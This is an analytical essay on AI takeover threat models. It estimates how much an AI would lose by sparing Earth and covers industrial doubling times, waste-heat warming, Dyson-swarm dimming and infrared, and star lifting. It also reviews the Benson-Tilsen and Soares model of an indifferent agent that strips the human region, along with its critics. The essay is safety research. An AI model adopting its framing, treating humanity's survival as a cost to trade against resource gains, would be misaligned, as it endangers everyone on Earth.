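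In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that keeping people physically alive would slow an AI's industry by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He expects this delay to matter more than any other use of resources. He expects sparing Earth to take more than keeping people alive, although people sometimes quote his one-month figure for it. His limit of a billionth of resources for preserving the planet allows a delay of up to five and a half years, while his trillionth for uploads allows about two days.

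Both men present these as guesses. A simple way to test them is to count how many times an AI's industry would have to double to make up for the care it took:

delay ≈ doublings lost × time per doubling

Suppose that protecting Earth leaves an AI with an eighth of the machinery it would otherwise have had, so it needs three more doublings to catch up. If its industry doubles every year, it loses three years, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of what it could have reached. If the doubling takes a week, it loses three weeks, or about 10⁻¹¹. The faster its industry grows, the less it loses by sparing Earth. Christiano similarly says that views like those at MIRI, which he finds implausible, would suggest a delay of hours or days.

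The delay also matters only if it postpones the launch, and an AI might want to wait anyway. Ord points out that a year's wait would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft even one part in 5 billion faster. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, probes launched at 80% of the speed of light can reach over six times as many galaxies as probes launched at 50%. If an AI was going to spend ten years improving its probes, and could do the research without wrecking Earth, taking an extra year to build its factories might not delay the launch.

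### How fast could AI-run industry grow?

The most detailed estimates come from Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts from US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. Binder replaces the workers with robots and computers, then calculates how long all this equipment would take to produce a copy of itself if nobody consumed anything. With 2017 production methods, it would take about a year.

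His longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, also accounts for poorer ores and the time it takes to build things. With these included, output doubles every 1.2 years if plants run as they would in a wartime emergency, and every nine months if they run nonstop. The first doubling would be slower because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools, and Binder expects the changeover to take several years. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

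The series also gives a rough estimate of how much time an AI would lose by not burning fossil fuels, which is one way of protecting Earth. Before accounting for construction delays, Binder's automated economy grows at a rate of 0.79 a year on fossil fuels and 0.45 on solar panels and batteries. Dividing 0.69 by each rate gives doubling times of about 10.5 and 18.5 months, so an AI that used only solar power would lose about eight months per doubling. Oil wouldn't provide this advantage for long, because an economy four times the present size would have used up most of the reserves, though coal would last longer. Over three doublings, going without fossil fuels would delay an AI by up to two years, which would lose it about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ of what it could reach. That fraction is below Greenblatt's billionth, but a two-year delay is 24 times Christiano's month. The estimate also covers only one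 precaution. The AI would also have to avoid overheating the planet, for example.

So with present technology a month looks too short. An AI that can lose only a month can give up at most about 6% of its machinery if industry doubles once a year, but 95% if it doubles once a week, because it could rebuild that much within the month. Christiano's and Greenblatt's guesses make more sense if superintelligent AIs invent much faster ways of building things, which they probably would.

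Nobody knows how much faster output could grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that it could double every few years or even months at current rates of making factories and robots. It also suggests peak doubling times of days or weeks, based on how quickly living things copy themselves. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls this kind of analogy weak evidence. Fruit fly populations can double in days, but industrial growth requires steel and computer chips, which fruit flies don't have to make.

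Energy sets a firmer limit. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. A stock of such panels can grow by at most a tenth a day, so it needs about a week to double even if nothing else slows it down. According to Epoch AI, Binder has designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in weeks. A power system is only part of an industry, but an AI with one like this would have much less reason to burn coal or forests.

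Many economists expect much slower growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that weak links will restrain any growth explosion, because production depends on many tasks and the ones that improve slowly hold back the rest. Binder replies that if humans still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then someone would probably have automated those tasks too. If Jones and Tonetti are right, humanity would have more time before an AI could do all this. But the AI would also take longer to recover each doubling it gave up, so sparing Earth would delay it more.

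Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury gives another check. It begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. The panels power machines that dig up rock and throw it into space, where other machines turn it into more collectors. Each batch takes five years to process and put in place. The power from each batch speeds up the digging, and Mercury is gone in 31 years, with most of it going in the last four. Growing from one square kilometre to a full sphere takes about 55 doublings, so the average doubling time is about seven months, close to Binder's fastest figure. (They admit that cooling the planet's core during the work might be a problem.)

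In this plan, an AI needs only the first batch of equipment from Earth. If it stripped Earth to send a thousand times as much, it would skip about ten doublings and finish nearly six years sooner. A six-year delay would forfeit about a billionth of everything in reach, which is Greenblatt's upper guess for the loss from preserving the planet. If the doubling time were one week, the extra equipment would save ten weeks, or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of everything in reach.

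Sparing Earth also differs from keeping the human economy as it is, with people consuming about four-fifths of what they produce. Binder estimates that an automated economy that reinvested only half its output would take 20 months to double instead of about a year. An AI that handed over half of everything it made would lose far more time than one that left people their planet and let them run their own farms and power stations.

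### An impatient AI

All these estimates assume an AI that cares as much about what it will have in ten billion years as about what it has today. An AI that values each year's results 1% less than the previous year's would lose about 0.08% of everything it wants if it were delayed by a month, which is 55 million times what a perfectly patient AI would lose.

Even slight impatience would undermine the argument that an AI would give up little by sparing Earth. Greenblatt warns that an extremely small motive to keep humans alive might not be enough if a month's delay made an AI lose much more than a millionth of what it values. It would lose a millionth at a discount rate of only 0.0012% a year. People and companies commonly discount future money by several percent a year, so an AI that picked up similar habits would lose far more than a millionth.

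An impatient AI would also have little interest in distant galaxies. At a discount rate of 1% a year, something that will happen in a thousand years is worth less than one part in 20,000 of the same thing now, and the nearest large galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away. Such an AI would compare Earth with what it could get from the Solar System and perhaps a few nearby stars.

An AI might act impatiently even if it did not value quick results for their own sake. If it expected a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, it would have reason to discount future results by about 1% a year until the danger passed. An AI racing others for resources would also have reason to hurry, because a lead of a few days could win it a much larger share. Christiano lists both high discount rates and conflict between AIs among the more likely reasons an AI would kill people, ahead of complete indifference.

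But Greenblatt also thinks most kinds of impatience would make a takeover less likely. Suppose an AI wants to calculate as many digits of pi as it can by Friday. It would gain nothing from asteroids or a Dyson swarm, and would want every computer on Earth immediately. But it would have little reason to spend years preparing to seize them, and people could probably satisfy it by lending it a data center for the week.

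## What an AI's industry would do to Earth's heat and sunlight

An AI could make Earth unlivable without wanting anything on the planet. Its factories would give off heat, and its solar collectors would block sunlight and emit infrared radiation. How hard this would be to prevent depends on the industry's size and location.

### Waste heat on the ground

Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. Earth can lose that heat only as a radiator in orbit does, so by the same fourth-power law its temperature rises with the fourth root of the total heat:

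new temperature = old temperature × (1 + added heat / absorbed sunlight)^(1/4)

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates like a body at 255 kelvins (−18 °C). The ground is warmer, averaging about 288 kelvins, because greenhouse gases trap heat. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, or one six-thousandth of the absorbed sunlight, so its waste heat barely warms the planet so far. If industry gave off as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, Earth would have to radiate twice as much. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the radiating temperature would increase by a factor of about 1.19, from 255 to about 303 kelvins. Humanity's power use would have to double 12 or 13 times to reach that level.

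Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this formula to estimate how long a technological species can keep increasing its energy use before its planet becomes uninhabitable. They take their danger levels from earlier research. A fast warming of 6 kelvins might cause ecosystems to collapse worldwide. At 12 kelvins, heat stress could make large areas uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At about 42 kelvins, the planet could start losing its water to space. The table applies their formula to a surface at 288 kelvins.

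| Warming | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of today's power use | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kelvin | 1.4% | 84 | 6.4 |
| 6 kelvins | 9% | 500 | 9 |
| 12 kelvins | 18% | 1,100 | 10 |
| 42 kelvins | 72% | 4,300 | 12 |

Balbi and Lingam find that if energy use grows by at least 1% a year, a planet like Earth stays habitable for less than 1,000 years from the start of its industrial growth. That limit is generous, because they start with a planet at the cold edge of the zone where water can stay liquid. For Earth today, nine doublings at 1% a year would take about 630 years. An AI whose industry doubled every year, roughly Binder's estimate for an automated economy, would complete them in nine years. More efficient machines would not help for long, because cutting waste heat to a tenth allows only about three more doublings.

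The model gives the whole planet one temperature and assumes that clouds, ice and greenhouse gases stay as they are. When Balbi and Lingam tested it on the waste heat that industrial regions might produce in 2100, it gave 0.36 kelvins of warming, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54. It probably underestimates large warmings too, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. The oceans would delay some of the warming, but by years rather than centuries at these power levels.

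An AI could ruin the planet with a tiny fraction of the available energy, if it used that energy on the ground. The 10¹⁶ watts that would warm Earth by 6 kelvins are less than a ten-billionth of the Sun's output, so this danger is easy to miss when comparing an AI's industry with the Sun.

*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* and *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* both mention the danger that an AI would boil off the oceans as coolant. This would cool the machines but not the planet, because the steam would rise, condense and release its heat into the air, and Earth would still have to radiate that heat into space. Boiling all the oceans would take about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules. An industry that gave off as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun would need about a thousand years to do it, even if none of the heat escaped. People would die long before that,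 because humans can't survive for long in very humid air above about 35 °C.

Solar panels on the ground would add less heat than nuclear or fossil power, because most of the light they absorb would have warmed Earth anyway. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, covering the whole planet in perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 kelvins, because they would absorb the light Earth now reflects. Panels that were 20% efficient and covered all of Earth's land would supply about 270 times humanity's present power use. An AI that relied on them would fill the deserts, then the farms and forests. It would run out of land after about eight doublings of today's power use, before waste heat alone had warmed the planet by 6 kelvins.

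### Limiting the heat

Balbi and Lingam mention several ways to keep a planet cool, including reflective particles in the atmosphere, sunshades in space and moving industry off the planet. A sunshade would work at first. To cancel 6 kelvins of warming, an AI would have to block about 9% of the sunlight. If its industry kept doubling, the AI would have to block 17% after one doubling and 34% after two. After three and a half doublings, it would have to block all the sunlight, and crops would have failed by then.

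An AI could keep expanding its industry for much longer in space than on the ground. If it limited its warming of Earth to 1 kelvin, it could still use 84 times as much power on the ground as humanity uses today. A tenth of that power could lift a million tonnes out of Earth's gravity in about six minutes. An AI that could already build factories in space might therefore lose little time by respecting this limit, but one that still depended on factories on the ground would lose more, because it would have to stop expanding them after six doublings.

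Any AI with large enough plans would eventually have to move its industry off Earth. If it tried to use 1% of the Sun's output here, Earth's surface would have to reach about 19,000 kelvins to radiate away the heat, more than three times the temperature of the Sun's surface. This supports Moravec's and Tipler's prediction that AIs will go to space. But physics wouldn't force an AI to leave before Earth became too hot for people, since machines can work at temperatures that would kill a human.

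### When a swarm would dim Earth

Armstrong and Sandberg describe a swarm of solar collectors, built from Mercury's material, that would orbit the Sun at about Mercury's distance. Large, light mirrors would focus sunlight onto heat engines, which would turn about a third of it into useful power. Because the collectors would lie between Earth and the Sun, a complete swarm would cut off Earth's sunlight.

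Earth would stay bright for most of the construction. Most of Mercury would be dismantled in the last four of the plan's 31 years, and each batch of material would take five more years to become working collectors. Most of the dimming would therefore come between about years 32 and 36, after Mercury was gone. If the swarm's area doubled every seven months, it would block 1% of the sunlight about four years before it was complete, 10% two years before, and 50% seven months before.

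The same fourth-root formula shows how much Earth would cool if it received no extra heat from the swarm. Losing 1% of its sunlight would cool it by about 0.7 kelvins, which is less than humanity has warmed it so far. Losing 10% would cool it by about 7.5 kelvins, which is probably more than the temperature difference between today and the last ice age. Losing half would lower its average temperature to about −31 °C. If people waited for an obvious change in the weather before objecting, they would have perhaps two or three years left.

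A swarm doesn't have to orbit at Mercury's distance. Jack Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, designed one that orbits Mars, where it would not shade Earth. He ruled out Earth partly because people live there, and preferred Mars to Mercury because Mercury is hot and hard to reach. But his design was for human builders who wanted to match humanity's power use in 2019. An AI that wanted as much power as possible from each tonne of material would have a reason to build closer to the Sun. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres*, finds that the best use of mass is generally a very small, hot sphere near the star.

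### Leaving a gap for Earth

Leaving a gap between solar collectors for Earth's sunlight would be difficult, even though Earth receives only a tiny share of the Sun's light. The gap would have to follow Earth, and collectors closer to the Sun move faster than Earth does. Collectors at Mercury's distance would circle the Sun every 88 days, so they would keep drifting through the gap.

One solution would be to leave a permanent gap in the swarm along the whole ring that Earth's sunlight passes through over a year. Seen from the Sun, Earth is about 0.005 degrees wide, so the ring would take up about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere. That is about 100,000 times the area Earth needs at any one moment.

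Even this is too small, because it treats the Sun as a point. The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, and light from its edges has to reach Earth too. At Mercury's distance, a gap that let Earth see the whole Sun would have to be about 860,000 kilometres wide, and a fixed ring of that width would take up about 0.7% of the sphere. Most of the light through the gap would miss Earth, so the AI could recover it with a second set of collectors further out. It would then lose little light but would have to build and coordinate more machines.

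The AI also couldn't keep the ring clear just by leaving some orbits empty. A swarm that catches light in every direction needs belts of collectors tilted at many angles, as Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) explains, and only a limited number of belts can fit without crossing. Every tilted orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice per lap. In principle, collectors could hover in place on the pressure of sunlight, but only if they weighed less than about 1.5 grams per square metre. A film of iron a thousandth of a millimetre thick, like the one Armstrong and Sandberg suggest, weighs about 8 grams per square metre.

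The AI would lose less sunlight if each collector turned edge-on whenever it passed between Earth and the Sun. On average, a collector would spend only about seven minutes a year edge-on, plus the time it took to turn. If it turned edge-on every time it crossed the ring, wherever Earth was, it would lose nearly three days of sunlight a year.

The AI would have to keep this up for as long as the swarm existed. It would need to track all the collectors, prevent collisions and remove broken ones. If a tenth of the collectors stopped turning aside and nobody removed them, Earth would lose about a tenth of its sunlight. So an AI that designed the swarm to spare Earth's sunlight, but later stopped caring about Earth, could freeze the planet by neglecting maintenance.

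### The heat from the collectors

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares writes that the biosphere will freeze if an AI encloses the Sun. A note to *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* says that infrared from the panels around the Sun would cook Earth unless the AI aimed it carefully. Either could happen, depending on where the panels send their waste heat.

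A swarm can't store the Sun's output forever, so, as Wright points out, it has to radiate away all the energy it takes in, including the energy it uses for computing. If a complete swarm at Mercury's distance radiated equally in all directions, Earth would receive as much energy as it does today, but as infrared. Its average temperature would be about 5 °C if it absorbed all of that heat. The sky would be dark, and the swarm would appear as a disc about 85 times as wide as the Sun looks now. Plants can't live on infrared, so they would die even though the oceans wouldn't freeze straight away.

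Earth would get colder if the AI sent some of the energy elsewhere. If the AI launched probes with the third of the sunlight that the heat engines turn into useful power, Earth would receive only two-thirds as much heat and cool to about −22 °C. If no heat reached Earth from the Sun or the swarm, heat from the planet's interior would keep the surface at only about 34 kelvins (−239 °C).

Leaving a gap in the swarm for Earth's sunlight without controlling the infrared could be worse for Earth than leaving no gap. Yudkowsky argues in his MIRI essay that an AI that didn't care about humans would not leave even a small one. If an AI did, but let the swarm radiate in all directions, Earth would get its normal sunlight plus about the same amount of energy in infrared. Its radiating temperature would rise from 255 to about 318 kelvins, more than it would if humanity's power use doubled 12 times.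 To prevent this, the AI could use flat radiators that faced away from the plane of Earth's orbit, so that mostly their edges pointed at Earth. A superintelligence could easily do that, but it would have to design the whole swarm with Earth in mind.

Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, studied using solar panels as the collectors. Panels work badly when hot, and a full sphere at Mercury's distance would run at about 630 kelvins. He concludes that only a sphere outside Earth's orbit could keep the panels cool enough while letting life on Earth continue. Earth would still get its sunlight, but it would also get infrared from the sphere on all sides. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, a complete sphere would warm Earth by about 140 kelvins.

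A rough calculation gives a similar result for a sphere just outside Earth's orbit. The sphere would have to be about 394 kelvins to radiate all the Sun's energy from its outer surface. Peters's figure for that distance, as reported in pv magazine, is about 400 kelvins. Earth would absorb heat from the sphere's inner surface as well as its normal sunlight, which would raise Earth's radiating temperature by about 155 kelvins.

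The warming depends heavily on the sphere's size. For a sphere with a radius of 2.13 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is Earth's distance from the Sun, the same calculation gives about 57 kelvins. A sunshade couldn't fix that, because the sphere's infrared alone would deliver more heat than Earth now absorbs from the Sun. To keep the warming to about 6 kelvins, a complete sphere would have to be eight times as far from the Sun as Earth is, which would give it about 65 times the area of a sphere at Earth's distance.

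Peters therefore proposes a partial sphere at 2.13 AU that would turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 kelvins. Its panels would cover 22% of a full sphere at that distance and use 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about 40% of Mercury's mass. That works out to a layer about a fifth of a millimetre thick, similar to an ordinary solar cell, so thinner panels would need much less silicon.

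The warming is only 3 kelvins partly because the panels in Peters's design have a black outer layer that radiates heat away from the Sun. If the panels radiated equally from both sides, the warming would be about 7 to 9 kelvins. An AI could cancel the 3 kelvins with a sunshade near Earth that blocked about 4% of the sunlight. The shade would cover about 5 million square kilometres, roughly one part in 50 billion of the panels' area.

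The partial sphere would generate 1.56 × 10²⁵ watts of electricity. If the AI used a billionth of that to run machines on Earth, their waste heat would warm the planet by about 9 kelvins, three times as much as the sphere itself would.

### Taking matter out of the Sun

An AI might also want the Sun's matter. *On Eating the Sun* argues that matter is useful for computing because the physical limits on a computer's speed and memory depend on its total energy, most of which is in its mass. An AI could also remove the Sun's hydrogen and fuse it in its own power plants, wasting less of the energy.

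David Criswell proposed star lifting, which means removing matter from a star, in 1985. He and later researchers mostly saw it as a way to help planets. The Sun is slowly getting brighter and will eventually make Earth too hot for life. A lighter star burns its fuel more slowly, and *Lazarus Stars* (2022) calculates that removing mass at the right rate could keep the sunlight steady. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) simulated removing 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year, which would take about 1% of the Sun's power. In the simulation, Earth stays in the habitable zone for 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion.

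An AI that wanted the Sun's matter for its own use would have no reason to choose that rate. A star's brightness rises with roughly the 3.5th power of its mass, so if the Sun lost half its mass and reached a new equilibrium, it would shine about an eleventh as brightly. Earth's average temperature would fall below −100 °C. If the removed matter left the inner Solar System, the Sun's weaker gravity would also let Earth drift outwards and cool further.

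Using sunlight alone to remove half the Sun's matter, a process called star lifting, would take 20 billion years at the rate in the 2026 simulation. Using all the Sun's output instead of 1% would still take about 200 million years. Fusion could make it much faster, because fusing one kilogram of hydrogen releases enough energy to lift more than 3,000 kilograms off the Sun. But fusion plants would also produce heat, and if they gave off as much as the Sun does, in all directions, Earth would overheat long before the Sun grew dim. Protecting people from star lifting is probably a problem for much later, though an AI that had spared Earth until then would still have to solve it.

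### Would early industry or the swarm do more harm?

Christiano thinks people pay too much attention to Dyson spheres. In his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he writes that rapid industrialization ruining Earth's climate is both much more important and easier to believe.

The numbers mostly support him. Waste heat could wreck ecosystems after about nine doublings of today's power use, long before the roughly 36 doublings needed for a swarm of solar collectors to capture 1% of the Sun's light. Industry's other side effects, such as carbon dioxide, toxic chemicals and the loss of farmland, could harm people sooner. An AI with plans for other galaxies would lose far more by slowing its early growth than by giving up Earth's sunlight.

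The swarm could be the first serious danger if the AI needed very little from Earth, because launching the first machines for Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would do almost no damage to Earth's climate. This would require an AI that could build a tiny self-sufficient industry in space but had no use for the factories it already controlled on Earth. I expect most AIs would use both, which makes Christiano's order more likely.

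In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that people would die merely as a side effect of industry, because they would fight back. He thinks it could happen only if humanity lost all its power almost at once. His objection is strongest for the slower scenarios. If the planet took nine years to warm by 6 kelvins, people would notice, and anyone who could still damage the factories would have time to try. The objection is weaker if the AI has already taken over, because people could then see what was happening but not stop it.

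### Sheltering people on a ruined Earth

An AI that wanted to keep people alive, but didn't care about the planet, could put them in shelters. A commenter under *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* worried about air, food and protection. These would be expensive by today's standards, but a rough estimate suggests that a large AI-run industry could easily supply them.

Most of the power needed to keep people alive in shelters would go into growing food. Each person would need about 10 kilowatts of light for crops, or 20 kilowatts of electricity if the lamps were 50% efficient. Eight billion people would need 160 trillion watts. If waste heat had doubled Earth's total heat, the air outside would average about 69 °C, and pumping heat out of the shelters might take another 50 trillion watts. The total is about ten times humanity's present power use, but less than 0.2% of the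 power used by the industry that had heated the planet. On a frozen Earth, the lamps would help keep the shelters warm.

Construction would take more planning. If each person's share of the housing and farms weighed 20 tonnes, the shelters would weigh 160 billion tonnes, about five times as much as the concrete the world makes in a year. An industry that built 500 times as fast as today's would need about four days. But the AI would have to finish the shelters and move everyone in before the heat or cold killed them, so it would have to start building before its industry reached full size.

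If the AI later took Earth apart, it would have to move the shelters into space. Lifting their 160 billion tonnes out of Earth's gravity would take at least 10²² joules, about as much energy as Earth absorbs from the Sun in a day. The people inside would survive, but they would depend on the AI for air, and the forests, oceans and nearly all other species would be gone.

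## Whether an AI with no concern for humans would leave anything unused

An indifferent AI would have no reason to build such shelters, so people's survival would depend on whether it had a use for the planet. It is tempting to judge this by comparing Earth with everything else the AI could have. The comparison that matters is between what the AI would get by using Earth and what it would spend to get it:

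net gain = value of what Earth yields − value of what the AI spends to get it

This formula doesn't include the rest of the universe. Within a year or two, a modern solar panel produces as much energy as it took to make, and it then works for another twenty years or more. A panel in the Sahara would pass the test even if there were a billion other deserts.

Resources elsewhere could still delay an AI's use of Earth without preventing it. While machines were scarce, the AI would put them wherever they brought the best return, which might sometimes be in space.

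### What the $77 is meant to show

Yudkowsky makes the same point using Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who would not send a stranger $77 of his $170 billion just because he could afford it.

In his MIRI essay, Yudkowsky insists that the analogy is narrow and doesn't imply that Arnault has never done any good. Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted one, but his $170 billion would explain very little of the purchase compared with his wanting the cookie. Random generosity would be unlikely to cover any particular thing, because at $77 each Arnault could buy only about 2.2 billion things, far fewer than the number of possible ones.

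The analogy is therefore a reply to people who assume that an AI will give up a little just because it will be rich. It is not evidence that AIs will lack concern for humans, a claim Yudkowsky argues for separately.

The Arnault analogy also fits some of Earth's resources better than others. It fits sunlight well, because a finished swarm would catch that light by default, so leaving it for Earth would be like Arnault giving away money already in his account. It fits Earth's metal less well, because the AI would have to extract the metal first, and whether it did so would depend on how hard that was as well as how useful the metal would be.

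### A model with regions and cheap lunches

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this choice. The model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At each step, an agent allocates its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Actions can change a region's state, use up resources or produce new ones. "Resources" here means anything that gives the agent more possible actions, including technology as well as energy and matter. The agent scores every possible state of every region and picks the strategy that leads to the highest total score at the end.

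An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score. An AI indifferent to Earth would give a forest and a layer of factories the same score, so it would act on Earth only to get resources for use elsewhere.

A cheap lunch is a way of acting in one region that gives back everything the agent put in, and more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of making solar panels.

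The main result, Theorem 2, concerns an agent that is indifferent to a region. Suppose a cheap lunch in that region would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere that scores higher than anything the agent could achieve across all the other regions without taking from this one. Then every one of the agent's best strategies takes something from the region.

The proof uses the agent's indifference to the region, which means the region adds the same constant to the total whatever happens to it. A strategy that takes nothing from the region scores at most u plus that constant. The strategy with the cheap lunch scores more, so a strategy that takes nothing can't be the best.

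Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares a little. Let Δu be the difference between the highest and lowest scores the agent gives to any state of the region. The agent will still take something from the region if

score elsewhere with the region's resources > u + Δu

The theorems guarantee only that the agent takes something. An AI that put one solar panel in the Sahara and stopped would satisfy Theorem 2. To conclude that it would use the whole planet, one has to apply the theorem again to whatever is left, one square kilometre at a time. The AI would stop when using the next square kilometre would take more resources than it yielded, or when it had no use for more.

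### A small example

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their results with a toy model called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The agent wants 1s. It can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1.

Suppose Earth is a region of four bits, and people like it the way it is, 1001. Space consists of a thousand regions of the same size, all 0. The AI starts with no energy and gets one point for every 1 in space. If it leaves Earth alone, it has to burn half of the 4,000 bits in space to get the energy to convert the other half, so it scores 2,000. If it also burns Earth's four bits, it can burn 1,998 bits in space and convert the other 2,002, so it scores two more points.

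In a universe where space has only one region of four 0s, the AI would score 2 if it spared Earth and 4 if it burned Earth. Burning Earth adds two points in the large universe too. This doubles the score in the small universe and raises it by a tenth of a percent in the large one, but a maximizer would burn Earth in both because its score would be higher either way.

The table shows what happens in the large universe if the AI also gets points for 1s on Earth.

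| Points for each 1 on Earth | What the AI does | Earth at the end | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Burns all four bits | XXXX | 2,002 |
| 0.1 | Burns all four bits | XXXX | 2,002 |
| 0.75 | Burns the 0s and keeps the 1s | 1XX1 | 2,002.5 |
| 2 | Turns the 0s into 1s | 1111 | 2,007 |

In the second row, the AI cares about Earth a little. Four 1s there would be worth 0.4 points, so Δu is 0.4. That is less than the two points it can gain elsewhere with Earth's energy, so by Theorem 3 it takes something. In this case it takes everything. It keeps Earth's 1s only when each is worth more than half a point.

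Earth never stays at 1001. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent in their toy model doesn't leave the human region alone, whatever its values. But Earth changes in the last row only because the AI can value nothing except 1s. If it got two points for every bit on Earth that stayed as people had left it, it would score 2,008 by not touching the planet, and less if it changed anything.

### Chimpanzees, anthills and the cost of attention

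Benson-Tilsen and Soares use their model to answer Tipler, who expects AIs to leave for space. They accept that an AI might find it easier to cool computers in space, or to collect sunlight in the asteroid belt, but it could do that and use Earth too. Tipler would have to show that stripping the biosphere would take more resources than it yielded. They find this hard to believe, because humans are much less capable and already get more resources from Earth than they use to extract them.

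*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, compares how such an AI would treat humans to how humans have treated chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are endangered, although many people care about them and hardly anyone wants to wipe them out. They live in forests that people want for wood and land. Humans had plenty of land elsewhere, but they could take the forests without giving any of it up. The comparison may be too hopeful, because some humans try to protect chimpanzees, and an indifferent AI would not try to protect us.

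Stephen Hawking made a similar point in a 2015 question-and-answer session, which the Future of Life Institute published as *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. He said that someone building a hydroelectric dam may have nothing against ants but will still flood an anthill that is in the way.

Indifference does sometimes spare things, as it has with ants. There are about 20 quadrillion of them, and most people give them no thought. The net-gain test explains this, because what people could get out of an ordinary anthill isn't worth the effort of collecting it. Where the land under the ants is valuable, people plough it or build on it.

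Earth could be safe in the same way if it were too small to be worth a superintelligence's attention. The model doesn't allow for this, because its agent can think about every region without using any resources. But managing Earth would probably take little energy compared with what Earth offers. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If managing Earth's resources took as much thinking as a billion human brains could do, and the AI's computers were no more efficient than brains, the thinking would use about one eight-millionth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI might overlook a cave or a small island for a while, but it would be unlikely to overlook a planet, especially the one it was built on.

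### Other things missing from the model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that a perfect maximizer would have to be nearly omniscient, and that a real AI might not find the best strategy. But an AI wouldn't have to discover anything clever to benefit from Earth, because humans have already built mines and power stations, and it would only have to keep expanding them.

The assumption of separate regions is a bigger simplification. In the model, one region affects another only through the agent's stock of resources, and the agent is outside all of them, so nobody can attack it. On Earth, people could bomb a data center or cut a power line. An AI that had not yet taken over would have to take that resistance into account, and might leave some places alone because of it. After a takeover, it would face much less resistance.

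The agent in the model also knows exactly what each of its actions will do. A real AI would face some risk of accidents, and this may be the best reason for it to care how small Earth's share is, because the less it stands to gain, the smaller the risk needed to deter it. Suppose an AI with a finished swarm believed that closing the gap over Earth had a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining the whole swarm. Its expected loss would be 10⁻⁹ of its income, about twice the gain of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so it would leave the gap open.

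Sparing Earth would also carry risks. Collectors that kept turning aside to let sunlight reach Earth might fail or collide, and people left alive might build another AI. Nobody knows whether sparing Earth or using it would be riskier, so caution could lead an indifferent AI to do either.

Uncertainty might also make an AI want to keep its options open. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligence with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. He shows that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and choices that give it more options later. This might give an AI a reason to keep Earth in case it turned out to be useful, since a biosphere is hard to rebuild. But the AI could keep seeds, genomes and detailed scans, and still use nearly all of the planet.

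### What the critics leave standing

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the results about indifferent agents plausible but not very new. As an example of such indifference, he writes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. He mainly objects to using such theorems to argue that AIs with a wide variety of goals would permanently disempower humanity. To support that claim, the theorems would have to show that even AIs that care about people would make catastrophic trade-offs.

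He sees several gaps in that argument. In the Bit Universe, the weight on the human region is fixed in advance, but designers would presumably choose it and could make it large. The agent is also a "wise fool", which would have to be clever enough to overpower humanity yet have goals as simple as counting 1s. Even today's systems can reproduce many human moral judgments, so he thinks people who expect a superintelligence to ignore morality have to argue for that view.

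Thorstad also suggests some simple fixes. Designers could have the AI estimate the probability, γ, that humans would judge an act not to be morally catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by γ. A safe plan worth 100 points would keep nearly all of them, while a plan worth 200 points with a γ of 1% would keep only two. This would work less well for very large gains, because a plan worth a million times as much as the safe one would still score far higher with a γ of 1%, and some AIs could value the reachable universe at far more than that. In his other version, the AI ignores every act whose γ is below some cutoff, which avoids this problem.

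Like his example of the bank robbery, these are reasons to doubt that an AI would be indifferent to humans, or to hope that designers could prevent that indifference, but they give an indifferent AI no reason to spare Earth.

Gallow, like Thorstad, argues that an agent may not pursue everything that would be useful to it, but his objection is more fundamental. An AI whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible wouldn't stop to gather resources, because that would delay it. He also warns against assuming that a superintelligence would face few downsides, since we can't tell what would count as a downside for it without knowing what it wants. He finds that agents with random desires have no general tendency to acquire resources.

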